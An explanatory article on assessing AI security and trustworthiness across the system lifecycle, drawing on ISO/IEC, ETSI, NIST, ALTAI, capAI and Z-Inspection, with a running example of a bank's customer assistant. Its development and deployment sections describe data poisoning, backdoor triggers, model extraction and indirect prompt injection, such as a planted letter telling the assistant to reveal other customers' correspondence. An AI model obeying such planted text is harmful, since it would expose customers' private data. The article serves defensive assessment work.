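# Security and trustworthiness assessment of AI systems from design to monitoring

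## The stages of an AI system's life and what can go wrong at each

Assessing the security and trustworthiness of an AI system means checking whether it withstands attack and whether people have good reason to rely on it. No single test can establish either, because an attacker may have tampered with the training data a year before release, and a system that passed its tests in spring may be running a new version of its software and handling different customers and documents by autumn. Cybersecurity agencies, standards organisations and researchers therefore organise their checks by the stages of a system's life, from planning to shutdown.

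### Terms and an example

Much of the shared vocabulary comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). It defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives that people have set. The model is the component that represents some part of the world mathematically. In machine learning, software works out the model's numerical settings (its parameters, or weights) from training data, instead of a programmer writing rules. The system also includes the databases, instructions and interfaces around the model. The lifecycle runs from the system's conception to its retirement.

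A machine learning system's test score is an estimate of its accuracy, the proportion of its decisions that are right, and it can go out of date because new data can shift that accuracy. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), written at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, contrasts such systems with a program that sorts numbers, which has one correct output, so a wrong output reveals a bug.

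AI security means protecting a system's data, model, software and outputs against deliberate attack. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI EN 304 223, 2025), a European standard, treats it as part of cybersecurity. Trustworthiness is broader. It is the degree to which someone can show that a system has the properties people rely on, such as reliability, security, privacy, fairness and transparency. If a chatbot misquotes a fee with no attacker involved, that is a failure of trustworthiness but not of security.

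A bank might buy a language model, which generates text, from an outside company and connect it to the bank's own documents. For each question, the software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The bank then lets this assistant answer customers.

In ETSI's terms, the company that made the model is the developer. The bank is the system operator because it runs the assistant, and also a data custodian because it controls the documents. If the bank trains the model further on its own records, it becomes a developer too, because ETSI's definition includes anyone who adapts a model.

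### Four ways of dividing the lifecycle

ISO/IEC lists eight stages. The 2023 guidelines for secure AI system development, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued with agencies in other countries, have four. ETSI has five phases and publishes a mapping of them onto the main ISO/IEC stages. The last column shows the seven stages in *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Where no official mapping exists, the table matches stages by the activities they contain.

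| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2023 agency guidelines | ETSI EN 304 223 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Secure design | Secure design | Plan and design |
| Design and development | Secure design; secure development | Secure design; secure development | Collect and process data; build and use model |
| Verification and validation | No separate stage | Part of secure development | Verify and validate |
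| Deployment | Secure deployment | Secure deployment | Deploy and use |
| Operation and monitoring | Secure operation and maintenance | Secure maintenance | Operate and monitor; use or impacted by |
| Continuous validation; re-evaluation | Secure operation and maintenance | Secure maintenance | Operate and monitor |
| Retirement | No separate stage | Secure end of life | No separate stage |

Sources differ on how many stages NIST's AI lifecycle has. Guidance on AI data from ASD's ACSC (2025), the Australian government's cyber security centre, and five American, British and New Zealand agencies lists six, ending with "operate and monitor". The seventh, "use or impacted by", which the guidance omits, refers more to people than to a period of time: end users, affected communities and advocacy groups who watch a system's effects and press for remedies. The stage names may change, since NIST's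 *Audience* (2023), the web edition of one chapter of the framework, carries a notice that a revised framework is in progress.

A single sequence also fits some systems badly. The Center for Inclusive Change's *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle*, a comment on NIST's 2022 draft, accepts the sequence for a product that buyer and developer build together. For an off-the-shelf product, the centre found that the sequence leaves out the buyer's procurement, deployment, monitoring and complaint handling. The bank is buying this kind of product. The model's developer collected the data, trained the model and released it before the bank began designing its assistant, so the bank inherits the results of work it did not see.

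### How NIST names the attacks

The attack names below follow NIST's current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sorts attacks partly by stage and partly by the attacker's goal. An availability attack stops other users from getting timely and reliable service. An integrity attack makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants, and a privacy attack extracts restricted information about the training data or the model. For generative systems, which produce text or images, NIST adds misuse, where the attacker gets round the developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

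The taxonomy leaves out accidental faults, such as inaccuracy, and conventional break-ins to the computers that run a model, so an assessor has to cover those as well. Vassilev and colleagues also point out that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on. Engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them, which is a strong reason to repeat an assessment after release.

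### Design

Things can go wrong at the start without an attacker, because an organisation may give an AI system a task it should not have. The bank's assistant might explain the terms of a savings account well but be poor at telling customers whether they can afford a particular loan, and later security controls will not fix the decision to give it that task. NIST makes all the parties jointly responsible for deciding whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool. As part of deciding whether to build the system, ETSI requires the developer or operator to document the problem it is meant to solve, the security risks and the planned countermeasures.

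Excessive permissions are the other typical design fault. Giving the assistant access to the bank's entire document store is convenient, but most questions need only a small part of it. Under ETSI's standard, a system may have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and someone must assess the risk of each permission. Restricting permissions limits later damage. If the assistant can read only published product terms, an attacker who takes control of its answers cannot use it to extract customer letters.

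Unused abilities cause a similar problem. ETSI gives the example of a model that handles several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a system that needs only one. Each unneeded kind of input gives an attacker another way in. The usual way to find such openings before anyone has built on them is to write a threat model, which describes who might attack, how, and with what effect.

### Development

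Data poisoning is the corruption of training data to make the trained model misbehave. An attacker can insert samples or alter existing ones. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish variants by their effect. Availability poisoning degrades the model for all users, while targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen inputs. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker ties a pattern, such as a small mark in an image or an odd phrase, to a particular output, and the model behaves normally until the pattern appears. Ordinary accuracy tests often miss backdoors because testers who do not know the pattern have no reason to include it.

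Poisoning a dataset can be cheap. Some very large datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content stays on the original sites. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different content at the same address, a technique called split-view poisoning. According to ASD's ACSC, gaining enough control of a dataset to poison it effectively often costs roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M. These prices put the attack within reach of people with few resources, but they do not show that anyone has subverted a model in commercial use this way.

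The countermeasure is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes whenever the file does. The curator publishes a hash for each item, and anyone who downloads the dataset discards items that don't match their hashes. This catches files replaced after the curator listed them, but not files that were already malicious. ETSI assumes that poisoned data will probably be discovered after training, if at all, so it requires developers to document where their public training data came from. A developer who has recorded the address and date of each item and later hears of a poisoned source can at least check whether the model was trained on it.

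The model may also arrive already tampered with. In model poisoning, an attacker alters the parameters directly, or a supplier inserts malicious code into the model. This concerns the bank more immediately than poisoned data does, because the bank receives a finished model and cannot inspect the training set. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of the components they share, and requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. A matching hash proves that the bank has the file its supplier released, but not that the supplier's training was not compromised.

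### Deployment

Once a system is open to users, its inputs become the main route of attack. In evasion, the oldest kind of input attack, the attacker makes small changes to an input so that the model misclassifies it. Researchers have made image classifiers classify stop signs as speed limit signs, and have used glasses to make them identify the wearer as someone else.

Language models are open to prompt injection, in which text in the model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The operator's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved documents all reach the model as text, and the model has no reliable way to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. In a direct attack, the user types the hostile instruction. In an indirect attack, the instruction is in material that the system retrieves. For example, someone might send the bank a letter with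 a line telling any software that reads it to quote other customers' correspondence. The assistant could then follow that instruction when it retrieves the letter weeks later to answer a question. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all four of the attacker's goals, so an assessor has a lot to test for.

A thief can steal a model by copying its file of weights in a conventional break-in. A thief can also send the model many queries and use the answers to work out its architecture or parameters, which NIST calls model extraction. Limiting how fast each customer can query the model makes extraction slower and easier to notice. ETSI requires developers to apply controls when they offer a model to outsiders through a programming interface, and gives these limits as an example.

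Attacks that query a model can also expose its training data. Membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in the training set. Model inversion uses the model's outputs to infer sensitive facts about the data; the closest term in the NIST taxonomy is data reconstruction, the recovery of the data's content or features. If the bank trained a model only on customers who had fallen behind on their loans, membership inference would reveal that a named person was in arrears, even if no figure from the account leaked. Model inversion might recover a detail such as the person's income.

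### Operation

A system can get worse even if nobody changes it. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results less valid. For example, the bank's customers may start asking about a product that did not exist at the time of testing, or a change in the law may make last year's documents misleading. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025), in its summary of the agencies' data guidance, attributes drift to changes in real-world conditions and poisoning to manipulation by an adversary. Operators can see either one as a gradual decline in the quality of answers. ETSI recommends that they analyse their logs for signs of both.

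Retraining the model is the obvious remedy for drift, but it carries its own risks. A course chapter on an EU code-hosting site, *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, describes catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained incrementally on new data loses its ability at earlier tasks because the new training overwrites what it had learned. Retraining from scratch avoids this but takes more computing. User feedback is also a hazard because attackers can supply it. ASD's ACSC wants operators to verify the model again each time new data or feedback enters it, and to protect that data as strictly as the original training set.

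Updates from a supplier are harder for the bank to control. A new version of the model may answer differently, refuse different requests or be vulnerable to attacks that the old version resisted, and the bank has tested only the old version. ETSI says developers should treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security testing. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a supplier can conform without doing this. The bank would be wise to require it in the contract.

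### Retirement

Switching off the bank's assistant leaves behind conversation logs, a searchable copy of the bank's documents, backups of both, and perhaps a version of the model trained on customer records. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* includes the model's weights among the places where personal data can survive, since a model may have memorised training examples. An archived model therefore needs the same access controls, encryption and eventual deletion as the records it was trained on.

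Connections can also remain after a system is retired. In the chapter's example, the owner retires a fraud detection system but leaves one interface switched on, so customers keep receiving false alarms. The chapter recommends planning the shutdown at the inception stage and listing everything that feeds the system or depends on it. ETSI requires the owner to involve the data custodians and to delete data and configuration details securely, both at shutdown and when a model or its training data passes to another organisation. Removing a file is not enough for secure deletion. One method, cryptographic erasure, destroys the keys to encrypted data so that any remaining copies become unreadable.

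### How security relates to trustworthiness

The 2023 guidelines describe cybersecurity as a precondition for an AI system's other good properties, including safety, privacy, fairness and reliability. NIST's framework instead makes "valid and reliable" the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, including security. It lists seven characteristics in all: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

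The agencies have a sound argument for treating security as a precondition. A model takes its decision logic from data, as ASD's ACSC puts it, so whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. Similarly, a fairness audit of the bank's model stays valid only while nobody tampers with the weights. But security doesn't guarantee the other properties, and NIST warns against systems that are highly secure but unfair, or secure, private and transparent but inaccurate. On most questions the two positions lead to the same practice, because NIST also holds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, so a serious security failure would make a system untrustworthy on either view. When security conflicts with another property, however, an assessor who regards security as a precondition will tend to protect it first, while one who follows NIST has to weigh the two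 in the context of use.

Explaining a model's decisions can help attackers as well as honest users. Suppose the bank also uses a model to block suspicious payments, and a customer asks why it stopped a transfer. A full explanation would list the amount, the hour and the unfamiliar recipient, with the weight the model gave to each. An honest customer could use this to correct a mistake, but a thief could use it to adjust later transfers until one gets through, which is an evasion attack. In the terms of Vassilev and colleagues, the explanation turns a black-box attacker, who knows almost nothing about the model, into a gray-box attacker, who has partial knowledge. ETSI recommends that developers make it easy for the people responsible for a system's outputs to assess them, for instance through explanations. It also recommends checking that outputs do not let users reverse engineer the non-public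 parts of the model. NIST suggests fitting the information to the person's role, so the bank's fraud analysts would see every weight and the customer would get a general reason. This reduces the conflict, but the bank still has to decide how much to tell a customer who may be the thief.

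## The first trustworthiness assessments built on lifecycle stages, 2019 to 2023

To show that its AI system is trustworthy, an organisation needs a procedure, with questions to answer, people to answer them and records that someone else can check. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers and public bodies in Europe developed the first such procedures by turning ethical principles into lists of questions, and then into criteria, tests and inspections tied to the stages of a system's lifecycle.

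### Seven requirements and a list of questions

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), an independent body, in June 2018. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Under the guidelines a trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people know when they are dealing with AI, and can supervise and stop it.
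2. Technical robustness and safety: the system resists attack, gives accurate results and has a fallback when it fails.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls the quality of all data.
4. Transparency: the organisation can trace and explain decisions, and tells users about the system's limits.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and works for people with disabilities.
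6. Societal and environmental well-being: the organisation considers energy use and the effects on jobs and democracy.
7. Accountability: outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

The guidelines included a draft assessment list, which organisations tried out in the second half of 2019. After fifty interviews with companies, the group published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (AI HLEG, 2020), in July 2020. ALTAI is a self-assessment that organisations complete for the systems they build, buy or use. The group recommends a mixed team of developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers. An online version converts the answers into a score for each requirement and a set of recommendations. In a disclaimer, the group's members decline to guarantee that a system assessed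 this way meets the seven requirements.

One security question is whether the organisation has red-teamed or penetration-tested the system, which means having people attack it to find its weaknesses. The bank with the customer assistant can answer yes or no without giving the testers' names, the version they tested, the attacks they tried or the results. A bank that hired specialists for a month and one whose staff typed in a few hostile questions one afternoon could both answer yes. Someone who wanted evidence would have to request the test report separately.

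Another question is whether the team considered different types of attack, such as data poisoning, model evasion and model inversion. AI HLEG defines model inversion as inferring the model's parameters, which NIST calls model extraction, so a team could check for one attack and report that it had dealt with the other. The examples also predate the wide commercial use of language models, so a bank working through them in 2026 gets no reminder to check for prompt injection.

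Some of the questions do cover the period after release. AI HLEG asks how long the organisation will supply security updates, and whether it has a way to decide when a changed system needs a new review of its robustness. The bank would need such a procedure when its supplier sends a new version of the model. But AI HLEG sorted the questions by requirement, not by stage, so the bank has to work out which ones to answer before buying the model and which to repeat every month. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, criticised the list as static because the questions are the same during design and after release, and ignore how a system changes.

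### Four assessments of the same system

In 2026, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud of SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, tested whether ALTAI works for a bought component. Their paper, *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, assesses the software that recommends products on a Norwegian platform for second-hand goods. The researchers first tried one requirement and compared notes. Each then completed the full list alone, and two senior employees of the platform completed it together.

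Scores differed widely across the four assessments. For transparency, one researcher's answers scored zero, the other two researchers' answers scored about three, and the company's scored about four. The scores were closest for technical robustness and safety, where all four were low.

The web tool has no "don't know" option, so the assessors guessed where they lacked information. They had no description of the training data, no bias analysis and no security test results. The platform's staff could not answer several questions either, because the company had bought the recommender as a standard product. The researchers did not ask the supplier for its documents because they wanted to reproduce an ordinary buyer's position. They expect ALTAI to work better for systems that an organisation builds itself, but the bank is in the same position as the platform.

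Tokas and colleagues conclude that the scores are not objective measurements and that the list's value lies in the discussion it prompts. When asked how useful the exercise had been for judging the recommender's quality, the company answered "Very little useful", though it also called the method thorough. This is a single case, and the researchers who found the discussion valuable had held it themselves, but it is enough to rule out relying on ALTAI scores alone. A bank that receives a transparency score of four from a supplier learns little unless it also sees the answers and the documents behind them.

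Better documents would remove only some of the disagreement. A test report can show whether a system withstood a given attack, but two fully informed people may still disagree about whether the system's effect on society is acceptable. Tokas and colleagues recommend recording such value judgements openly, along with the assumptions behind each answer.

### Fraunhofer's catalogue: risks first, then measures

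Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) translated a catalogue published in German in July 2021 into English as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Most of them work at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. The institute says that general guidelines such as AI HLEG's contain hardly any concrete requirements for companies, and that the catalogue can be used to derive specific criteria for each application.

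The catalogue covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessment begins with the damage that a failure in each dimension could cause. If the potential damage is low, the organisation records its reasons and assesses that dimension no further. For the others, it analyses the risks in detail and sets targets, with measurable criteria wherever possible. It then documents what it has done to meet them, in four groups: measures for the data, the AI component, its embedding (the ordinary software and procedures around it) and operation. Finally, the assessor judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether a measure in one dimension has harmed another.

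One of the bank's risks under safety and security is the hostile letter that makes the assistant quote other customers' correspondence. The target might be no disclosures in a test with several hundred such letters. On the data side, the bank could screen incoming letters before adding them to the searchable store. The AI component belongs to the supplier, so the bank can do little there except choose a model that resists injection better. Its strongest measure is in the embedding, where it can deny the assistant access to correspondence altogether. In operation, it would search the logs for answers that contain other customers' names.

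The developers or operators write this documentation, and either they or an outside assessor can judge it. The result is a reasoned case for each dimension, and a reader can dispute particular points in it, for example by arguing that several hundred letters are too few. Passing with a bare yes is much harder than under ALTAI, but the assessment also takes far more work. The organisation still sets its own targets, so an outside assessor has to examine the targets as well as the results.

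### capAI: forty items in five stages

Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022) arranged the whole procedure in *capAI* by lifecycle stage. They wrote it for the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. The Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems but does not explain in detail how to carry one out. The core of the procedure is an internal review protocol with forty items. For each item they name the person who must confirm it, and for many they specify supporting evidence.

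| Stage | Number of items | Example of an item | Evidence | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 9 | The team has defined performance criteria | Requirements specification | Project manager |
| Development | 11 | The team has checked the data for accuracy, completeness and traceability | Data impact assessment | Project manager |
| Evaluation, including deployment | 11 | The team has identified patterns of failure | Failure analysis, such as a study of wrong predictions | Data scientist |
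| Operation and retirement | 9 | The team has identified the risks of changing data and drift | Short description of the risks | Product owner |

A fourth role, the top manager responsible for AI, answers for the organisation's values and governance. Naming a person for each item addresses a difficulty in the Norwegian study, where everyone had to answer everything. Floridi and colleagues also want the team to set the success criteria before it writes any software, because people under pressure to finish a project are tempted to choose criteria that the finished model already meets.

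The procedure has three outputs. The organisation keeps the completed protocol internal but may have to disclose it in a legal dispute, as it would its accounts. A summary datasheet goes to the EU's public database of high-risk systems. An optional scorecard gives customers an overall risk score and details of the system's purpose, data, bias and governance.

The protocol is weak on security. Its testing items cover patterns of failure, and performance on extreme values and on protected attributes such as sex. Testing extreme values can miss attacks, because an attacker chooses inputs for their effect and a hostile letter may look entirely normal. The bank could complete every testing item without trying a single prompt injection. For many other items, the only evidence is a "short description" of the work by the person responsible for it.

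### The NIST framework and the Berkeley taxonomy

In January 2023 NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the source of the seven lifecycle stages and seven characteristics described earlier. The practical part consists of four functions:

- Govern: the organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities and trains staff. This supports the other three functions throughout the system's life.
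- Map: it describes the system's purpose, setting and risks and the people it affects, in enough detail to decide whether to go ahead at all.
- Measure: it chooses metrics, tests the system against them and tracks the risks over time. One of the listed outcomes is that the organisation has evaluated and documented security and resilience.
- Manage: it ranks the risks, decides how to treat each one, and plans how to respond to failures and recover from them, if necessary by switching the system off.

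NIST spreads testing across the lifecycle, not just the stage called "verify and validate". During planning, testers check the assumptions behind the design and data collection. During development, they validate the model. At deployment, they test the whole system in its real setting, and in operation they monitor it, track incidents and test again after updates. The bank would therefore test its assumption that published product terms can answer most questions before buying a model, and would test the model's resistance to injection again after connecting it to the documents.

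The organisation carries out the work itself, preferably with testers who did not build the system, and documents its decisions and results. It receives no score or certificate, and NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Two banks could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same assistant, and an outsider could only compare their reasons.

Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, filled in this outline in *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with 150 properties that contribute to trustworthiness, arranged under NIST's seven stages. The properties are concentrated in planning and design because the most critical decisions come early. Floridi and colleagues give the same reason for their own protocol. The bank can narrow the assistant's task or permissions in an afternoon while the system is still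 being designed, but may need months once customers depend on it.

The number of properties at a stage is nevertheless a poor measure of the work or risk involved. Planning raises many questions about purpose, responsibility and affected people, but a team can answer most of them in writing. Resistance to attack may be a single property, yet testing it can take a specialist team weeks, and a new attack can invalidate the results. If the bank measured its progress by the share of properties it had satisfied, it would seem well advanced before it had a system to test. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for finding overlooked questions than for measuring progress.

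### Z-Inspection: a team of experts examines a case

Roberto Zicari and colleagues began work in late 2018 on Z-Inspection, a process in which a team of specialists applies AI HLEG's requirements to one system in its actual setting. The process has three phases. During set-up, the organisers check the experts for conflicts of interest, assemble a team that might include engineers, lawyers, ethicists and people who know the field, and agree on what to examine. In the assessment phase, the team writes scenarios of how people use the system and lists possible problems in its own words. It then matches each problem to AI HLEG's principles and requirements and checks claims about the system against evidence. In the final phase, the team makes recommendations and, where necessary, arranges monitoring after release.

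Zicari and colleagues applied the process to software that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen. Dispatchers there were failing to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by roughly ten per cent. The software transcribes the call and alerts the dispatcher when the conversation suggests a cardiac arrest.

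The emergency service's researchers had tested the software twice. The first study used recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 were cardiac arrests. The software recognised cardiac arrests in a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers, and missed fewer of them. It also raised more false alarms: about 21 per cent of its alerts were correct, compared with 33 per cent for the dispatchers. The second study was a randomised trial on 5,242 live calls. The software recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did alone, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more than those without them. The service put the software into use in autumn 2020, before the trial's results were published.

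Testing the model alone would have missed this, because the benefit was lost between the alert and the dispatcher. The inspection team proposed checking whether dispatchers distrusted the alerts, overlooked them or had grown tired of false ones. The team grouped its concerns into ten issues. It was unclear whether dispatchers should obey an alert or merely consider it, and whether the software counted as a medical device. The software also missed more cardiac arrests when callers spoke a language other than Danish or had a heavy dialect.

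Only one of the ten issues was cybersecurity, and the team could say little about it because it had to treat the model as a black box. To preserve its independence, the team had no contact with the software's supplier and signed no confidentiality agreement. It was still not fully independent, since researchers from the emergency service are among the paper's authors, who describe the exercise as a joint self-assessment. Some findings also needed checking. For example, one of the ten entries records that dispatchers had no part in designing the system, but the paper also describes workshops where they helped design the alert. Zicari and colleagues left verification and recommendations for later work, so the paper documents open problems but no resulting change to the software.

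*Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues, 2024) describes a later inspection of a system that the Dutch province of Friesland was developing to map grass on heathland from satellite images. Between May 2022 and January 2023, the team combined Z-Inspection with a fundamental rights assessment that the Dutch government recommends to public authorities.

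Interoperable Europe's *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, a case study on a European Commission website, reports that the maps were 80 per cent accurate, against 65 per cent for maps made by people, but that the technical group judged the prototype unready for deployment. The training dataset was too small to be representative, and the ground surveys needed to check the maps took place only once every twelve years. The system's accuracy could drift far from 80 per cent between surveys, and the province would have had no reliable way to tell. The ecologists on the team questioned the use of only two grass species as signs of nitrogen pollution. The ethics group found no direct infringement of privacy or autonomy, but warned that the maps could affect farmers indirectly if they led to stricter rules.

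Boonstra and colleagues report that taking part in the inspection helped the province design its future digital infrastructure and outline an ethical framework. Interoperable Europe lists the system as still in development. This is consistent with the province having followed the advice not to deploy it, but does not prove that the inspection was the reason.

### Do these assessments reward paperwork?

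One objection to self-assessment is that it rewards organisations for filling in forms. Answering yes is easy, and a company with a good compliance department can give flawless answers about a system that leaks customers' letters. Floridi and colleagues themselves warn of "ethics bluewashing", in which organisations make unsupported claims so that their systems seem more ethical than they are.

The objection applies most strongly to assessments of how an organisation works. The Lamarr Institute's *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* distinguishes process testing, which rests on the assumption that good processes lead to good applications, from product testing, which examines the application itself. The process looked respectable in Copenhagen, where the service had studied old recordings, trained its dispatchers and run a pilot month. Only a controlled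 trial of the product in use revealed that the alerts were not helping dispatchers recognise more cardiac arrests.

Defenders of the lists can reply that the lists force organisations to keep records that later audits depend on. Without written records, nobody can reconstruct a year later which data went into a model or which version passed a test. The AI HLEG list includes questions about whether an auditor could trace the development process and the sources of the training data. The published cases support the defenders' reply. In Norway, where such records were missing, the assessors guessed. In Copenhagen, the inspection team could not rebuild the model, but it obtained an anonymised dataset from the trial and reproduced the trial's findings.

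The reply is convincing for records such as logs, lists of data sources and dated test reports, because an auditor can compare them with the system or repeat the test, and may find that their author was wrong. It is much weaker for a ticked box or a short description by the person whose work is under review. If an organisation also keeps its protocol confidential, the public can check only a scorecard that the organisation compiled itself. The bank should therefore ask its supplier for the underlying test reports, even if the supplier offers a completed checklist.

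### Where the methods stand in 2026

ALTAI is still available as a web tool, and Tokas and colleagues used it for their study. They want its maintainers to add a way to express uncertainty, to link each recommendation to the answers that led to it, and to adapt the questions for organisations that buy their AI.

Fraunhofer offers its catalogue free of charge. Fraunhofer's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI* reports successful tests in numerous pilot projects, though this is the developer's own account. The publication gives independent certification as the eventual goal.

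The posted version of capAI dates from July 2022, two years before the AI Act became law, so a company would have to compare every item with the final text before relying on it. An undated page on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the tool as being validated with firms. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) still cites it as a notable exception in a literature that has mostly neglected the details of such procedures.

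NIST has yet to revise its framework. Z-Inspection now has a network of more than 100 experts, but each assessment takes a team months, so the method is hard to apply to many systems. According to Interoperable Europe, the method's developers plan guidance on which systems justify the full process, and a faster version in which language software would help consolidate the experts' findings.

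## The first joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies, 2022 to 2023

Early trustworthiness assessments, including capAI and the Copenhagen inspection, covered security only briefly. From 2022, government cybersecurity agencies published their own AI guidance, which took attacks on AI systems as its starting point.

### Why the agencies stepped in

In August 2022, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) pointed out that many people building AI systems did not know how attackers could exploit them. Its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) refers to studies in which many practitioners were unaware of their algorithms' weaknesses or had no tools to look for them. Data science courses do not always cover security. Software that lets people train models without writing code adds to the problem, because its users may not think of themselves as developers.

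In a blog post about language models, the NCSC warned that no failsafe measure against prompt injection existed, and that the risk would grow as companies connected models to other applications. Lindy Cameron, the NCSC's chief executive, said that nobody could rely on retrofitting security in the years to come, or expect individual users to carry the risk alone (Tech Wire Asia, 2023). The UK hosted an international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Claire W writes in the NCSC blog post *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* that the summit stressed a "secure by design" approach, in which makers build protection in from the start.

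The agencies could cite few recorded attacks on AI systems. The NCSC could point to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations and that users fed malicious material. But *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023) reports a survey of 139 industry practitioners in which evasion made up 2.1 per cent of the findings and poisoning 1.4 per cent. Most of the attacks had hit ordinary computer infrastructure. The low figures may mean that attacks on models were rare, or that companies without the right tools failed to notice them. Either way, the agencies were acting largely on laboratory results and their own expectations.

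### Two forerunners

The NCSC developed its 2022 principles by red-teaming a generic machine learning project, examining each step as an attacker would. The principles cover a system from the first decisions to the end of its life, with a separate part on models that keep learning from their users. For each principle, the NCSC gives the reason, the goals and some possible methods. For instance, a dishonest worker could poison a dataset by labelling examples wrongly, so the NCSC suggests dividing the data so that nobody labels a large share of it. It also suggests giving users a plain answer instead of a confidence score with several decimal places, because an attacker can make small changes to an input and use the score to learn which ones bring an evasion attack closer to success.

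The NCSC states that its principles are neither a checklist nor a framework for grading systems. Researchers had proposed many defences, but few people had tried them outside the laboratory. A machine learning specialist told Tech Monitor that the principles were a positive step but "vague" on details. The NCSC issued a new version in May 2024, according to DataGuidance's *UK*. The updated text, *Machine learning principles*, still does not specifically cover reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward that developers now commonly use on language models.

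Polemi and Praça wrote their framework for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in June 2023. They treat an AI system as one asset among many in an organisation's computer infrastructure, and arrange existing good practice in three layers:

- General: the organisation secures the computers, networks and procedures that surround the AI system, as it would for any other software.
- AI-specific: it matches each threat to countermeasures. Against poisoning, for example, it cleans the training data and enlarges the dataset so that a few malicious samples have less influence.
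- Sector-specific: it adds the practices of its own industry. The framework covers energy, health, cars and telecommunications, where the two researchers had found relevant guidelines, so the bank with the customer assistant would find nothing written for finance.

Polemi and Praça also sent a questionnaire to the national authorities responsible for cybersecurity or AI in EU countries, and ten replied. None had AI-specific security metrics that companies were required to use, and some were waiting for guidance from the AI Act. The sample is small, but these were the bodies likely to supervise AI systems.

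### The November 2023 guidelines

In late November 2023 the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the 20-page *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. It lists 21 other agencies and ministries as partners, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the contributors. According to the NCSC's press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, 18 countries took part, including all members of the G7 as well as Chile, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea. Neither China nor the EU as a body took part, although six EU members did.

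The guidelines cover every kind of machine learning, and CISA stressed that they were not only for the most advanced models. The agencies first set out who is responsible for what, then list 17 items in four stages.

### Who answers for security

NCSC and CISA define a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The company that made the bank's model is a provider, and the bank is too, because the assistant carries the bank's name. The bank is also a user of the model, because the agencies count providers as users when they build an outside component into their own systems.

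Users can rarely see inside such a component and often lack the expertise to judge it. NCSC and CISA therefore say that the provider should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. The provider should build in protection where it can and make the most secure setting the default. If it cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what risk they and their customers are accepting and advise them on how to use the component safely.

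The model's developer cannot eliminate prompt injection, for example, so it should tell the bank that the risk remains, and might advise not giving the assistant access to customers' letters. The bank should likewise reduce the risk as far as it can and warn its customers about what remains, for instance that a manipulated document could lead to a false answer.

The rule gives the work to the supplier, which has the knowledge to do it. But the supplier also decides which risks it cannot remove, and warning customers about a risk costs less than fixing it. A supplier could add a sentence about prompt injection to its terms of use and consider its duty done. The bank should ask which defences the supplier has tried and how many attacks still succeed. The agencies attach no penalty to the rule, so contracts and the law still determine who pays when a customer loses money.

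### Secure design

The design stage begins with staff awareness, which matters for every kind of attack. A project manager who has never heard of indirect prompt injection will not ask why the assistant needs to read incoming letters. NCSC and CISA want managers to understand the threats, developers to be trained in secure coding, and users to receive guidance on the risks particular to AI. A team could spend a morning reading MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on machine learning systems, and mark the ones that might work on its own design.

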